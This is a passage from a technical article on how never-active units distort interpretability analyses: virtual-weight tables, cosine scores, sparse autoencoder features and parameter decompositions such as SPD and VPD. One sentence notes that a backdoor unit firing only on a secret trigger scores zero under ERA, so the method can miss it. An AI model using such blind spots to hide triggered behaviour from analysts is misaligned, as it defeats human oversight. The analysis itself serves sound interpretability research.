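Suppose vᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and wⱼ = (1, 0.5). The virtual weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, regardless of whether either unit ever fires. If unit i fires with an activation of 2, it adds 2 to the pre-activation of unit j. If unit i never fires, it adds nothing. If unit i fires with an activation of 2 but unit j has a bias of −5 and no other input, the pre-activation of unit j only rises from −5 to −3, so unit j still outputs zero.

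A connection can therefore matter only if both of its units are live. If a share p of the units in one layer and a share q in the other are silent, the share of virtual weights with at least one silent end is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If 10% of the units in each of two layers are silent, 19% of the virtual weights between the layers involve a silent unit. If 70% are silent in each, about the level that Voita and colleagues found in some OPT layers, the share is 91%. Two such layers in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, with 36,864 units each, have about 1.36 billion virtual weights between them, of which only about 122 million connect two live units. The share is higher for longer paths, and 97% of the paths through three such layers include a silent unit.

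Removing a negative virtual weight into a silent unit can make the unit fire. Suppose unit j is silent and its pre-activation peaks at −0.5, on an input where unit i fires with activation 2 and the virtual weight from i to j is −0.4. The connection contributes −0.8, so removing it alone would raise the pre-activation to 0.3 and make unit j fire. An experiment that removes one connection at a time would make this one look important, although deleting unit j altogether would change nothing on the training data.

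### How large chance alignments get

The size of these meaningless entries depends on the width of the residual stream. The cosine of two random d-dimensional vectors (their dot product divided by both lengths) averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. At a width of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, the standard deviation is about 0.036.

A table of cosines between two layers of 3,072 units each has 9.4 million entries. If the cosines were random, the largest would be about 0.19, roughly 150 would exceed 0.15, and about 26,000 would exceed 0.1. A single silent unit's best match in the other layer would have a cosine of about 0.13, because it is the largest of 3,072.

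Chance alignments are smaller in wider models. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has a width of 9,216, so the largest cosine among 1.36 billion pairs of random vectors would be about 0.06.

These figures apply to units whose weights are independent random draws. A unit that learned something before it became inactive can have much larger virtual weights, which may look sensible because the connection once worked.

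Selection can also produce a systematic pattern, because the input weights of never-active units tend to point away from the average input. Suppose their average cosine with the mean of the residual stream is −0.2, and an earlier live unit writes in a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to that mean. The average cosine between the live unit's output weights and the never-active units' input weights is then about −0.1. In the table, the live unit would appear to inhibit thousands of later units that never fire.

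### Normalized scores restore weights that decay had shrunk

Researchers have good reason to prefer cosines to raw virtual weights, because scaling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias up and its output weights down to match changes the raw virtual weights but not the network's function. Dividing by the lengths of the weight vectors removes this arbitrary factor.

Taking the cosine also removes the effect of weight decay. Decay shrinks both rows without changing their directions, so the raw virtual weight between two silent units falls while their cosine stays the same. The table below gives the largest values that arise by chance among 9.4 million pairs at width 768, for weights with an initial standard deviation of 0.02. The values with decay assume 100,000 steps of AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0003.

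| Weight decay | Largest chance virtual weight | Largest chance cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.00014 | 0.19 |

A live pair whose weight vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 has a raw virtual weight of 0.1, about 700 times the largest chance value under the stronger decay. But if pairs were ranked by cosine, it would fall behind thousands of pairs that have no effect.

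The same happens with any score that divides by a unit's own scale. A z-score, for example, measures how many standard deviations an entry lies from its row's average, so multiplying the whole row by 0.05 doesn't change it.

When a row has collapsed under Adam with an L2 penalty, its remaining weights of around 10⁻¹⁰ are left over from the optimizer's oscillation, but cosine similarity still normalizes them like any other row. PyTorch's cosine function treats lengths below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸, but a row of 768 such weights has a length of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so this would only reduce its scores to about a quarter of the true cosine.

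The length of a neuron's weight vector can carry useful information. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons with large weights because weight decay tends to shrink weights that aren't useful. Most of these neurons were uninteresting, but the one with the 15th largest weights in one model appeared to adjust how confident the model's predictions were. It had the smallest direct effect on the token scores of any neuron in that model, so a search by those effects would have ranked it last.

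An analyst could keep both advantages by multiplying the cosine by the amplitude of each unit (the length of its input weight vector times the length of its output weight vector). This score doesn't depend on the arbitrary factor, and it still falls when weight decay shrinks a silent unit's weights, but it wouldn't help in a network trained without weight decay.

### Interference weights between live units

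Large virtual weights can be meaningless even when every unit is live. When there are more features than residual stream dimensions, the features can't all be perpendicular, and their overlaps produce interference weights.

In 2025 Olah and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model that compresses 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and is trained to recover them. They measured each virtual weight's contribution by removing it and recording the change in loss. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

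In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated target, useful and interference weights overlapped so much in size that no cutoff could separate them.

A 2026 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread looked for interference in a real but tiny language model, a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its 1,024 ReLU units with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the layer's output using a larger set of features that rarely fire. They then computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores.

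They gave each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness estimates how far it moves the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. For a weight w that runs directly to the score of output token j, the effectiveness is

½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over about 537 million tokens of text. The score is low if the source rarely fires or if token j is never a plausible continuation when it does.

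The clearest case of interference is the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output. It favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, because other parts of the model override it.

Large virtual weights can also be useful. One feature that fires on Chinese text has its largest weights to the tokens that begin Chinese characters, and removing these weights raises the loss.

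Overall, the size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its effect. Helpful and harmful weights appeared across the whole range of sizes. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. At every level of pruning, removing the smallest weights first raised the loss more than removing the least effective first.

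The remaining weights are too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48% were helpful on average, which would be more than 150 million across the whole model. The group estimates that the top 2.4% would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness.

Another 12.7% of the sampled weights were dead, meaning they had no measured effect on the loss. These could come from silent transcoder features or from tokens that never occur in the text, and the study doesn't report how many of its features were silent. The transcoder was trained with Adam and no weight decay, so the weights of any feature that went silent would not have shrunk.

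Removing an interference weight can change how well the model performs, unlike removing a silent unit and its virtual weights. The "utions" weight, for example, did slight harm, so removing it slightly improves the model. Extra width reduces interference because features have room to overlap less. It also makes silent units' chance alignments smaller, but it doesn't make those units fire.

### Weighting connections by joint activity

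An analyst can suppress both problems by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two units fire together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used two such scores on features from transcoders. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = E[hᵢ · 1(hⱼ > 0)] × (wⱼ · vᵢ)

where 1(hⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target fires and 0 when it doesn't. It is the average amount that unit i adds to unit j's pre-activation, counting only inputs on which unit j fires. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs on which the target fires strongly:

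TWERA = (E[hᵢhⱼ] / E[hⱼ]) × (wⱼ · vᵢ)

Suppose two features each fire on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 1. If they always fire together, ERA multiplies their virtual weight by 0.01 and TWERA multiplies it by 1. If they fire independently, they fire together on one token in 10,000, and the multipliers fall to 0.0001 and 0.01. If they never fire together, both scores are zero. *Circuit Tracing* found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, went unused in this way across millions of tokens.

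The scores therefore remove every connection of a silent unit but only some interference. If the source is silent, hᵢ is always zero, and if the target is silent, the indicator in ERA is always zero. TWERA becomes 0/0 for a silent target, which software will usually report as an invalid number, so the analyst has to set such entries to zero or drop silent targets first. An interference weight between features that fire together sometimes shrinks without disappearing.

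Neither score alone would have removed the "utions" weight, because an output token has no silent state. For output tokens, the effectiveness formula uses the token's probability in place of an activation.

Weighting connections by joint activity can also hide real ones. If unit i reliably switches unit j off, the two never fire together, so ERA is zero even though the connection is important. The one-layer study avoids this by recomputing the target's activation without the connection. For one feature that fires on line breaks, the most effective connections from the current token included negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from firing on those tokens.

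Another drawback is that the scores depend on the text used to compute them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA values often differ substantially from the raw weights, which makes the method sensitive to the choice of dataset. This matters most for backdoors. A unit that fires only on a secret trigger is inactive on ordinary text, so ERA scores its connections as zero, just as it does for a unit that can never fire.

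### Silent features in learned dictionaries

The transcoder in the one-layer study leaves out any silent ReLU units of the original model, because it learns only to reproduce the layer's output and silent units add nothing to that output. But a transcoder can have silent features of its own, and so can a sparse autoencoder, a similar network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of rarely active features.

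A sparse autoencoder computes feature activations z = σ(W(x − b) + c), where σ sets most activations to zero. It reconstructs the input by scaling each feature's output vector by that feature's activation and summing the results. A feature that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, for the same reason that a silent ReLU unit gets none.

The share of silent features varies widely between models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with the same settings on many models. Almost no features were silent for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. For the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. They could train autoencoders with no silent features on every language model they tested,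 so the problem may be much worse for people who study biology and vision models.

They trace most of the difference to the average of the activations. Call γ the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When γ is large, a feature's pre-activation depends mostly on whether its weights point along the mean or against it. For random initial weights, the predicted share of features that never get above zero is

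Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. The formula gives almost no silent features at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and about 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. The limit is 50%, because half of all random directions point against the mean.

In autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features on each input, more features never activate, because a feature must also rank among those k. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, the corresponding formula predicts that 98% never activate at γ = 15, which matches the share the group measured for AlphaFold3 before any training. Subtracting the mean from the activations first cut that share to under 5%.

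The silent features in such an autoencoder are therefore selected for input weights that point against the mean activation, like silent ReLU units in a layer with positive inputs. Their virtual weights should be biased in the same direction.

Other silent features may have plausible weights because of the methods used to revive them. One method periodically resets a silent feature's weights toward inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Another, AuxK, trains silent features to reconstruct the remaining error. If such a feature still doesn't fire, its weights may point in directions that occur in the data, so someone who reads only the weights could describe it convincingly.

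Many training recipes also fix each feature's output vector at length 1. A silent feature's output vector is then as long as every other feature's, so raw virtual weights are no more useful than normalized ones for identifying silent features.

### Data-free readings and whether they filter silent units

Despite these problems, recent papers have added to the case for reading weights without data. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that recorded activations show when a feature fires but not what would change if it didn't. Reading weights can also take much less compute. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weights of every neuron in less than a minute per model, while storing the inputs that most strongly activated the neurons of one model took them about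 25 hours.

**Vocabulary projection**, a common data-free reading, computes virtual weights between a feature and the model's tokens. Projecting a feature's input weights onto the token embeddings suggests which tokens activate it, and projecting its output weights onto the output vectors suggests which tokens it promotes. Silent features also get ranked lists of tokens. These lists can look meaningful because variants of one word have similar vectors, so a random direction that aligns with "weather" probably also aligns with "Weather".

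Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep only outliers, which for GPT-2 are tokens with a z-score above 4. If the scores of a random direction followed a normal distribution, about 1.6 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would pass by chance. They also search for strong connections from features in earlier layers, using a z-score threshold of 3. By the same calculation, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer of a Gemma transcoder would pass.

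Their forward-pass check drops any token that doesn't activate the feature. No token activates a silent feature, so it gets no input description and has none to pass on to later layers. The check doesn't cover the tokens that a feature promotes, which they say may be noisy and can't be validated. A version of the method that includes these tokens could therefore still describe a silent feature.

The method gave checked descriptions to 59% of GPT-2's features, 33% of Gemma's and 25% of Llama's. The paper attributes the shortfall mainly to features that depend on context. The remaining features would also include any silent ones.

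Liu and Deng describe no step that removes silent features. They count a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. About 24% of the features for Gemma-2-2B met both criteria. Labels that a language model assigned from the same token lists mostly matched theirs, but this comparison doesn't test whether a feature ever fires.

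Their causal test is stronger. They removed semantic features while the model ran on text that activated them. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature moved the predicted token's score more than removing a non-semantic feature of similar size. The test supports the method only for live features, because silent features have no activating text to test on.

Liu and Deng's attention analysis is more vulnerable to distortion from silent features. It simulates how strongly each feature would attend to every other feature in the dictionary. All these features compete for a fixed total of attention, so silent ones can reduce the attention given to live ones. Liu and Deng acknowledge that the simulated competition is stricter than the real one, in which only a few hundred features might be active at once.

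Other studies compare what a unit reads with what it writes by taking the cosine between its input and output weights. A positive cosine suggests that the unit strengthens a direction already present in the residual stream, and a negative one suggests that the unit weakens that direction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the most frequently active neurons in GPT-2 models nearly always had strongly negative cosines, and that few neurons of any kind had cosines above about 0.8 or below about -0.8.

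A unit with untouched random weights would have a cosine near zero, within about ±0.1 at width 768. Such units can't be mistaken for strengthening or weakening neurons, but they dilute the statistics.

Gerstner and Schütze applied this idea to 12 models with gated units, using a cutoff of 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons wrote along a direction that they also read. This is a share of all neurons, so dead ones would lower it. If 28.6% of a layer's neurons were dead, as Dewulf and colleagues found in the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, a measured share of 25% would mean 35% of the live ones.

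Gerstner and Schütze's plots also contain some evidence against a large silent population in these models. For each neuron, they plotted the cosine between its gate and output weights against the cosine between its other input weights and its output weights. At Llama-3.2-3B's width of 3,072, untouched random neurons would form a tight cluster within about 0.05 of the origin. They expected such a cluster because they had classed so many neurons as writing in unrelated directions, but they didn't find one. Its absence doesn't rule out neurons that learned something before they went silent, because those could be anywhere in the plot.

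## The effect on parameter decomposition

The parts of a parameter decomposition must add up to the full weight matrices, so they must include the weights of never-active units. In a table of virtual weights, each never-active unit has its own row or column. A decomposition can instead combine such a unit's weights with weights the model uses, so that the resulting part appears to do something it never does. How often this happens depends on what the method's losses penalise.

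### The losses of the three methods

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits it into a sum of components, each the same length. Training adjusts the components to lower three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. The minimality loss trains the components so that few suffice for each input. To compute it, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's influence on the output, runs the network on the sum of the k most influential components, and penalises any difference from the original output. The simplicity loss penalises the singular values of those k components, which pushes each of them toward low rank.

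APD worked on toy networks, but every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the choice of k. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a cheaper method, SPD. SPD introduced the rank-one subcomponents and the estimates of causal importance described earlier. Each subcomponent has the form uvᵀ, where v reads from the layer's input and u writes the result. (These letters describe a subcomponent, so v here is not the output weights of a unit.) If g is a subcomponent's importance on an input, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

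m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

The masks never shrink a subcomponent with importance 1, and they can shrink one with importance 0 by any amount. SPD keeps the faithfulness loss. Two reconstruction losses penalise changes in the network's output, one with masks on all matrices at once and the other with masks on one matrix at a time. The last loss penalises high importance values, because otherwise the method could assign high importance to every subcomponent.

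Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) is the 2026 method that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model. It has five losses. Two come from SPD, the penalties on output changes under random masks and on high importance values. The third penalises output changes under adversarial removals. The fourth makes a subcomponent that is important on half of all inputs cost more than two that are each important on a quarter, so that unrelated jobs end up in separate subcomponents. The fifth penalises the Δ-component, which is whatever remains of a weight matrix after subtracting its subcomponents:

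Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

With Δ included, the parts always add up to W exactly.

| Method | Parts | Test of whether a part can go | Penalty on a part's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Vectors as long as the whole network | Gradient estimate, then a run on the top k | On the parts kept for that input |
| SPD | Rank-one matrices | Random partial removal | None |
| VPD | Rank-one matrices plus Δ | Random and adversarial partial removal | On Δ only |

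The last column turns out to matter most for silent units.

### Many ways to divide the same weights

The parts must add up to the weights because otherwise a method could invent parts that reproduce the network's outputs by some unrelated route. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training input has its own part, which only produces the right answer for that input. Adding up isn't sufficient, since one extra part could make up the difference between the invented parts and the weights. So they also require that any combination of unimportant parts can be removed without changing the output.

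For a silent unit, these requirements leave the answer open. Write wᵢ for the input weights of unit i, and u_c(i) for the entry of subcomponent c that belongs to that unit. Faithfulness requires

u₁(i)v₁ + u₂(i)v₂ + … = wᵢ

In VPD's language model, each feedforward input matrix takes 768 inputs and has 3,072 subcomponents. This gives 768 equations in 3,072 unknown entries for each unit. If the v vectors span the input space, 2,304 of those entries can take any value, and the other 768 can be set to keep the sum correct.

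For a live unit, the reconstruction losses narrow the choice. If a subcomponent has the wrong entry on a live unit, masking that subcomponent changes the unit's activation and usually the network's output. For a silent ReLU unit with bias bᵢ, any split gives the same output as long as the unit stays off, which means that

bᵢ + m₁u₁(i)(v₁ · x) + m₂u₂(i)(v₂ · x) + … ≤ 0

for every training input x and every permitted set of masks. This is an inequality, so it rules out some splits without picking a single one. The output matrix is even less constrained. There, a silent unit's entry appears in v instead of u, and the network multiplies it by an activation of zero.

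Braun and colleagues write that APD's components will ignore directions that have no downstream causal effect. That describes the components in use, but the faithfulness loss still requires some component to hold the ignored weights. The VPD paper notes that a ReLU unit's weights have no effect on inputs where the unit doesn't fire, and gives this as a reason to expect a network to use only some of its parameters at a time. Neither passage considers units that never fire, and the SPD paper does not discuss silent units in the networks it decomposes. The two examples below therefore follow from the definitions of the losses, not from experiments.

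### A live subcomponent that appears to drive a silent unit

The four-unit layer described earlier, with rows (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2) and inputs between 0 and 1, is small enough to decompose by hand. Its last two units have a bias of −5 and never fire. An obvious decomposition has three subcomponents:

- (2, 1, 0, 0)ᵀ(1, 0), which reads the first input and drives the two live units
- (0, 0, 1, 0)ᵀ(0, 2), which holds the third row
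- (0, 0, 0, 1)ᵀ(0, 2), which holds the fourth row

Now change the first two:

- (2, 1, 4, 0)ᵀ(1, 0)
- (0, 0, 1, 0)ᵀ(−4, 2)

The third row is still 4 × (1, 0) + (−4, 2) = (0, 2), so the sum is still exact. The first subcomponent is important whenever the first input is above zero, so its mask stays at 1. With mask m on the second, the third unit's pre-activation is

4x₁ + m(−4x₁ + 2x₂) − 5

This never exceeds −1, whatever the mask, so the unit never fires and the output never changes. The importance values also stay the same, so the two decompositions have the same value for every loss in SPD and VPD. The 4 could be any number up to 5, including any negative one.

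In the altered version, the first subcomponent drives only the two live units, but someone who reads its u vector would conclude that it mainly drives the third unit, twice as strongly as the first.

APD's simplicity loss applies to the singular values of the parts it keeps, and the stray weight raises the first part's singular value from √5 (about 2.24) to √21 (about 4.58). APD would get a lower loss by moving the stray weight into a component that it never selects, because the loss does not apply there. Braun and colleagues found that components often "die" in training, meaning that APD does not select them for any training input. For one toy network with 100 functions to recover, they supplied 130 components to allow for this.

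SPD dropped the simplicity loss to avoid shrinking the components. In toy networks, APD's components were 7–11% smaller than the weights they should have matched, while SPD's were within about 3%. But dropping the loss also removed the only pressure that would clear stray entries from the components in use.

VPD's training probably starts with many stray entries. For the first 400 steps, it adjusts only the subcomponents, and only to make them add up to the weight matrices. Gradient descent on that loss alone treats silent and live rows alike, and will tend to spread each silent row over many subcomponents. The other losses then begin to reshape the live rows, but they affect a silent row only if a mask makes its unit fire. The optimizer uses no weight decay at this stage, so nothing else shrinks the stray entries.

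Stray entries on silent units would distort some uses of a decomposition more than others. Bushnaq and colleagues label each subcomponent in VPD from the texts on which it is causally important, and stray entries don't affect which texts those are. But the team also measures how strongly a subcomponent activates as |u|(v · x), and |u| includes any stray entries. In the altered example, this doubles the first subcomponent's apparent activation. Stray entries would also produce false interactions in the team's planned analysis of how subcomponents combine at individual units.

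Editing a subcomponent can also activate a unit that was never active before. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the language model by hand, rewriting the u vector of a single subcomponent. Suppose someone doubles the first subcomponent in the altered example. The third unit's row becomes (4, 2), and when both inputs are 1 its pre-activation is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. The unit now fires and writes its leftover output weights into the network. The same edit to the original version would leave the unit inactive.

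### Removing a part can wake a silent unit

A bias of −5 leaves plenty of room for stray entries. With less room, removing a part can make the unit fire.

Suppose a silent unit has a bias of zero, and on some input two subcomponents contribute +1 and −3 to its pre-activation. The total is −2, so the unit is off. Without the second subcomponent, the total is +1, so the unit fires and adds its output weights to the residual stream. If the unit has been silent since the start of training, those weights are random, so the unit adds noise that the original network never produces.

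Suppose the first subcomponent is important on this input because it also drives live units, so its mask is 1. If the second has mask m, the pre-activation is 1 − 3m, which is positive whenever m is below 1/3. The unit stays inactive under every permitted mask only if the second subcomponent has a causal importance of at least 1/3. That subcomponent would then count as partly necessary, although it only cancels a contribution that the decomposition created.

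Removing both subcomponents would leave the unit off, since the total would be zero. Under VPD, this deliberately doesn't count as evidence that either is unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues treat subcomponents as unimportant only if every combination of removals is harmless, and they give a similar case in which two parts cancel each other's effect on the output and both count as important. This rule gives the right answer for the lookup-table decomposition, but for a silent unit it can assign importance to weights that have no role in the network.

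Training can avoid this problem by putting the whole row in a single subcomponent, and the losses favour that solution. If the subcomponent contributes −2, the pre-activation is −2m, which is never positive, so the subcomponent can have an importance of zero and add nothing to the importance penalty. One rank-one matrix can always hold one unit's input row exactly, so this works for every silent unit with a zero or negative bias. A unit with a positive bias is harder to handle because APD and SPD don't split biases and always leave them on, so removing the unit's whole row leaves only the bias, and the unit fires.

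The losses may not push training all the way to that solution, though. The reconstruction loss gives a silent unit's entries no gradient until some mask activates the unit, for the same reason that the original training stopped updating its weights. The gradient then changes the entries just until the unit is off again under that kind of mask, and disappears. Training can therefore stop at a split that barely keeps the unit off under the masks but still has many stray entries.

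There is some evidence that parts cancel each other in practice. Braun and colleagues built a ReLU network by hand in which many weights were exactly zero, and applied APD to it. Some of these weights were nonzero in some of the components. The run was fairly successful, since the network computed four trigonometric functions and the components mostly captured one each. However, they picked this run from many, and found APD especially hard to train on this network.

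Weight decay in the original network doesn't remove the problem. It shrinks a silent unit's row, but the decomposition could still split a row of nearly zero weights into two large parts that cancel. The same applies to the unit's output weights, which are also a sum of masked subcomponents. If masking activates the unit, it could then write a much larger vector than its shrunken weights suggest.

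### Random and adversarial removal

Random masks rarely expose a split into many parts that cancel each other. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each contribute 0.2 or −0.2 to a silent unit's pre-activation, 45 of them positive and 55 negative. Without masking, the total is 9 − 11 = −2. Under independent random masks, the total averages −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the unit fires about 4% of the time and its average activation is about 0.01.

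An adversary would keep the 45 positive contributions and remove the 55 negative ones, which gives a pre-activation of 9, about 900 times the average activation under random masks. Because that average is so small, a loss based on random masks would barely penalize the split, and it could remain after training with SPD. VPD's adversarial loss would either push training toward a cleaner split or raise the importance of the parts that keep the unit off.

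The VPD paper describes the same weakness in a different setting. In theoretical models that pack more circuits into a layer than it has neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little interference, which mostly averages out. An adversary can remove the inactive circuits whose interference is negative and keep those whose interference is positive, so that it adds up. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to treat inactive circuits as unimportant, so they consider complete robustness to an adversary too strict. Activating a silent unit works the same way, except that the interference comes from a unit the network never uses.

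To stop the adversary from exploiting noise in single texts, VPD limits how closely the adversary can tailor its masks to each text. In training, the masks carry over from one batch of text to the next, with three optimization steps per batch. In evaluation, all the texts in a batch share the same masks. These limits should protect against a unit that activates on one unusual text, but they probably do less for never-active units whose input weights point against the average activation. A subcomponent that reads the average direction contributes in the same direction on most texts, so removing it could activate the unit on many of them. The paper treats such widespread failures as a real defect of a decomposition.

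The published decomposition isn't very robust to the adversary. The KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The team also found that training without the adversarial loss produced decompositions that an adversary could make worse than random. These figures don't show that silent units were responsible, since interference between live circuits could produce the same result.

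The model also uses GELU instead of ReLU, so the examples apply only approximately. A GELU unit outputs about −0.0001 at a pre-activation of −4, which is practically silent, but −0.17 at −0.75. Masks that move a unit's pre-activation from −4 to −0.75 would change a GELU network's output but not a ReLU network's. This leaves less room for stray entries than in a ReLU network. The model has 12,288 feedforward units, and the published training details don't include a count of the nearly silent ones.

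### How much the Δ-component absorbs

The Δ-component looks like the natural place for inert weights. Its causal importance is zero by definition, so the random and adversarial masks can remove any fraction of it on any input, and the losses penalize any change this makes to the model's output. Removing any fraction of a silent unit's input row causes no such change if the unit's bias is zero or negative. Δ can also have any rank, so it could hold the rows of every silent unit in a layer.

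But VPD strongly penalises the size of Δ. Bushnaq and colleagues want to be sure that Δ holds no useful computation, because it can be more complicated than a subcomponent. The loss averages the squared entries of Δ over all the decomposed weights, about 28 million, and multiplies the result by 10 million. At the end of training, this term was about 24.0 of a total loss of 24.62. For other models, Bushnaq and colleagues advise raising the coefficient by factors of ten until the subcomponents alone reproduce the model almost perfectly, and they consider it safe to overshoot by a wide margin.

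If a silent unit's 768 input weights had kept a standard deviation of 0.02, a common initial value, then by a rough calculation leaving them in Δ would add about 0.11 to the loss. The random-mask reconstruction term was only 0.12. Putting the same weights in a subcomponent with zero importance would add nothing, so training should move inert weights out of Δ and into subcomponents where it can.

The final size of Δ limits how much of the never-active units' weights it could have kept. Its entries had a mean square of 0.0000024, or a typical size of about 0.0015. That is enough to hold the input and output weights of about 110 units if those weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Weight decay raises this limit by shrinking the weights. The model trained for 100,000 steps with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0003 to a tenth of that. If the decay worked as in AdamW, a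 weight that received no gradient would keep about 19% of its initial size, and Δ could hold the weights of about 3,000 units, or a quarter of the total. Both figures are upper limits, because Δ also contains leftovers from live units.

Removing Δ entirely only slightly raised the model's cross-entropy loss on held-out text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token), from 2.71 to 2.72. The increase is probably real. The team calculated that the original model had reached a loss of 2.72 after about 82% of its training compute, so the leftover weights still contributed something. If Δ had held only the weights of silent units, removing it would not have changed the loss.

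Most of the inert weights are probably in subcomponents that the method never uses. Of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The other 28,940 still count toward the sum that must match the network's weights. In toy networks without silent units, spare subcomponents can shrink to nothing. In one SPD experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues supplied 20 subcomponents where 5 were enough, and the other 15 had negligible size. In a network with silent units, the spare subcomponents would have those units' weights to hold.

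In the second layer of the language model, VPD found 848 alive subcomponents, of which 386 belong to the attention matrices. The other 462 belong to the two feedforward matrices, each of which can have a rank of up to 768. If both have full rank, as trained matrices normally do, alive subcomponents can account for at most 462 of their 1,536 dimensions, and spare subcomponents and Δ must hold the rest.

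Silent units can't explain all of this. The query matrix in the same layer can also have a rank as high as 768, and no activation function acts on its outputs, yet only 15 of its subcomponents were alive. Live parts of a network evidently contain many weight directions that the model hardly uses. Some could be random values from initialization that training barely changed, like the bulk in the spectra of attention matrices.

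Inert weights in spare subcomponents do little harm to interpretation, because researchers set those subcomponents aside. Stray entries in the alive subcomponents are the problem, and their number can't be determined from the size of Δ or the count of alive subcomponents. An analyst could find them by checking the u vector of each alive subcomponent for nonzero entries at silent units. Deleting the silent units before the decomposition would prevent the problem, because the decomposition would no longer have to account for their weights.

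### Targeted decomposition

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so a newer method handles only the inputs that a researcher cares about. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey add a high-rank catch-all component that covers all other data. They used this method to extract the part of a four-block transformer that processes CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the compute that the model's published decomposition took. In a 12-block transformer, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs.

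The catch-all component could solve the storage problem for never-active units, since it can have high rank and doesn't need to be interpretable. But if a training penalty keeps the catch-all small, as VPD's penalty does with Δ, the weights of these units would again tend to move into the targeted components.

Targeting also raises the number of units that behave like never-active ones. A unit that fires on news articles but never on CSS has no effect on the CSS outputs, so within the targeted components, those outputs constrain its weights no more than those of a never-active unit. The u vector of a CSS component could then have an arbitrary entry on a unit that matters for other text, unless the method also tests removals on that text. Such an entry could do more harm than one on a never-active unit, because strengthening or rewriting the CSS component could change how the model handles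 news articles. Vigouroux and Sharkey report negligible side effects from their edits to memorized sequences, which suggests that this didn't happen to any large extent there.

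## Finding and removing never-active units before the analysis

Removing never-active units before the analysis prevents most of the distortions in spectra, connection tables and decompositions, provided the analyst identifies the units correctly. An analyst can find them by running the network and counting activations, by proving that no permitted input activates a unit, or by looking for signs of inactivity in the weights alone. Only counting currently works reliably on large language models, and it can mistake rarely active units for never-active ones.

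### Counting activations

If a unit fires on a share p of all tokens, the chance that it stays silent on N independent tokens is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. Silence on N tokens therefore gives 95% confidence that the unit fires on fewer than 3/N of all tokens. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* says that Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced it.

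Voita and colleagues ran 20 million tokens through OPT, which limits a silent unit's firing rate to one activation in about 7 million tokens. OPT's training corpus had 180 billion tokens, according to the summary in *Dolma* (2024), so a unit that was silent on the whole sample could still fire up to 27,000 times in the corpus. OPT trained on 300 billion tokens in total, repeating much of the corpus, and the unit could have fired up to 45,000 times during training. By the earlier estimate for OPT, a hundred activations that push in the same direction are enough to overwrite a unit's initial weights.

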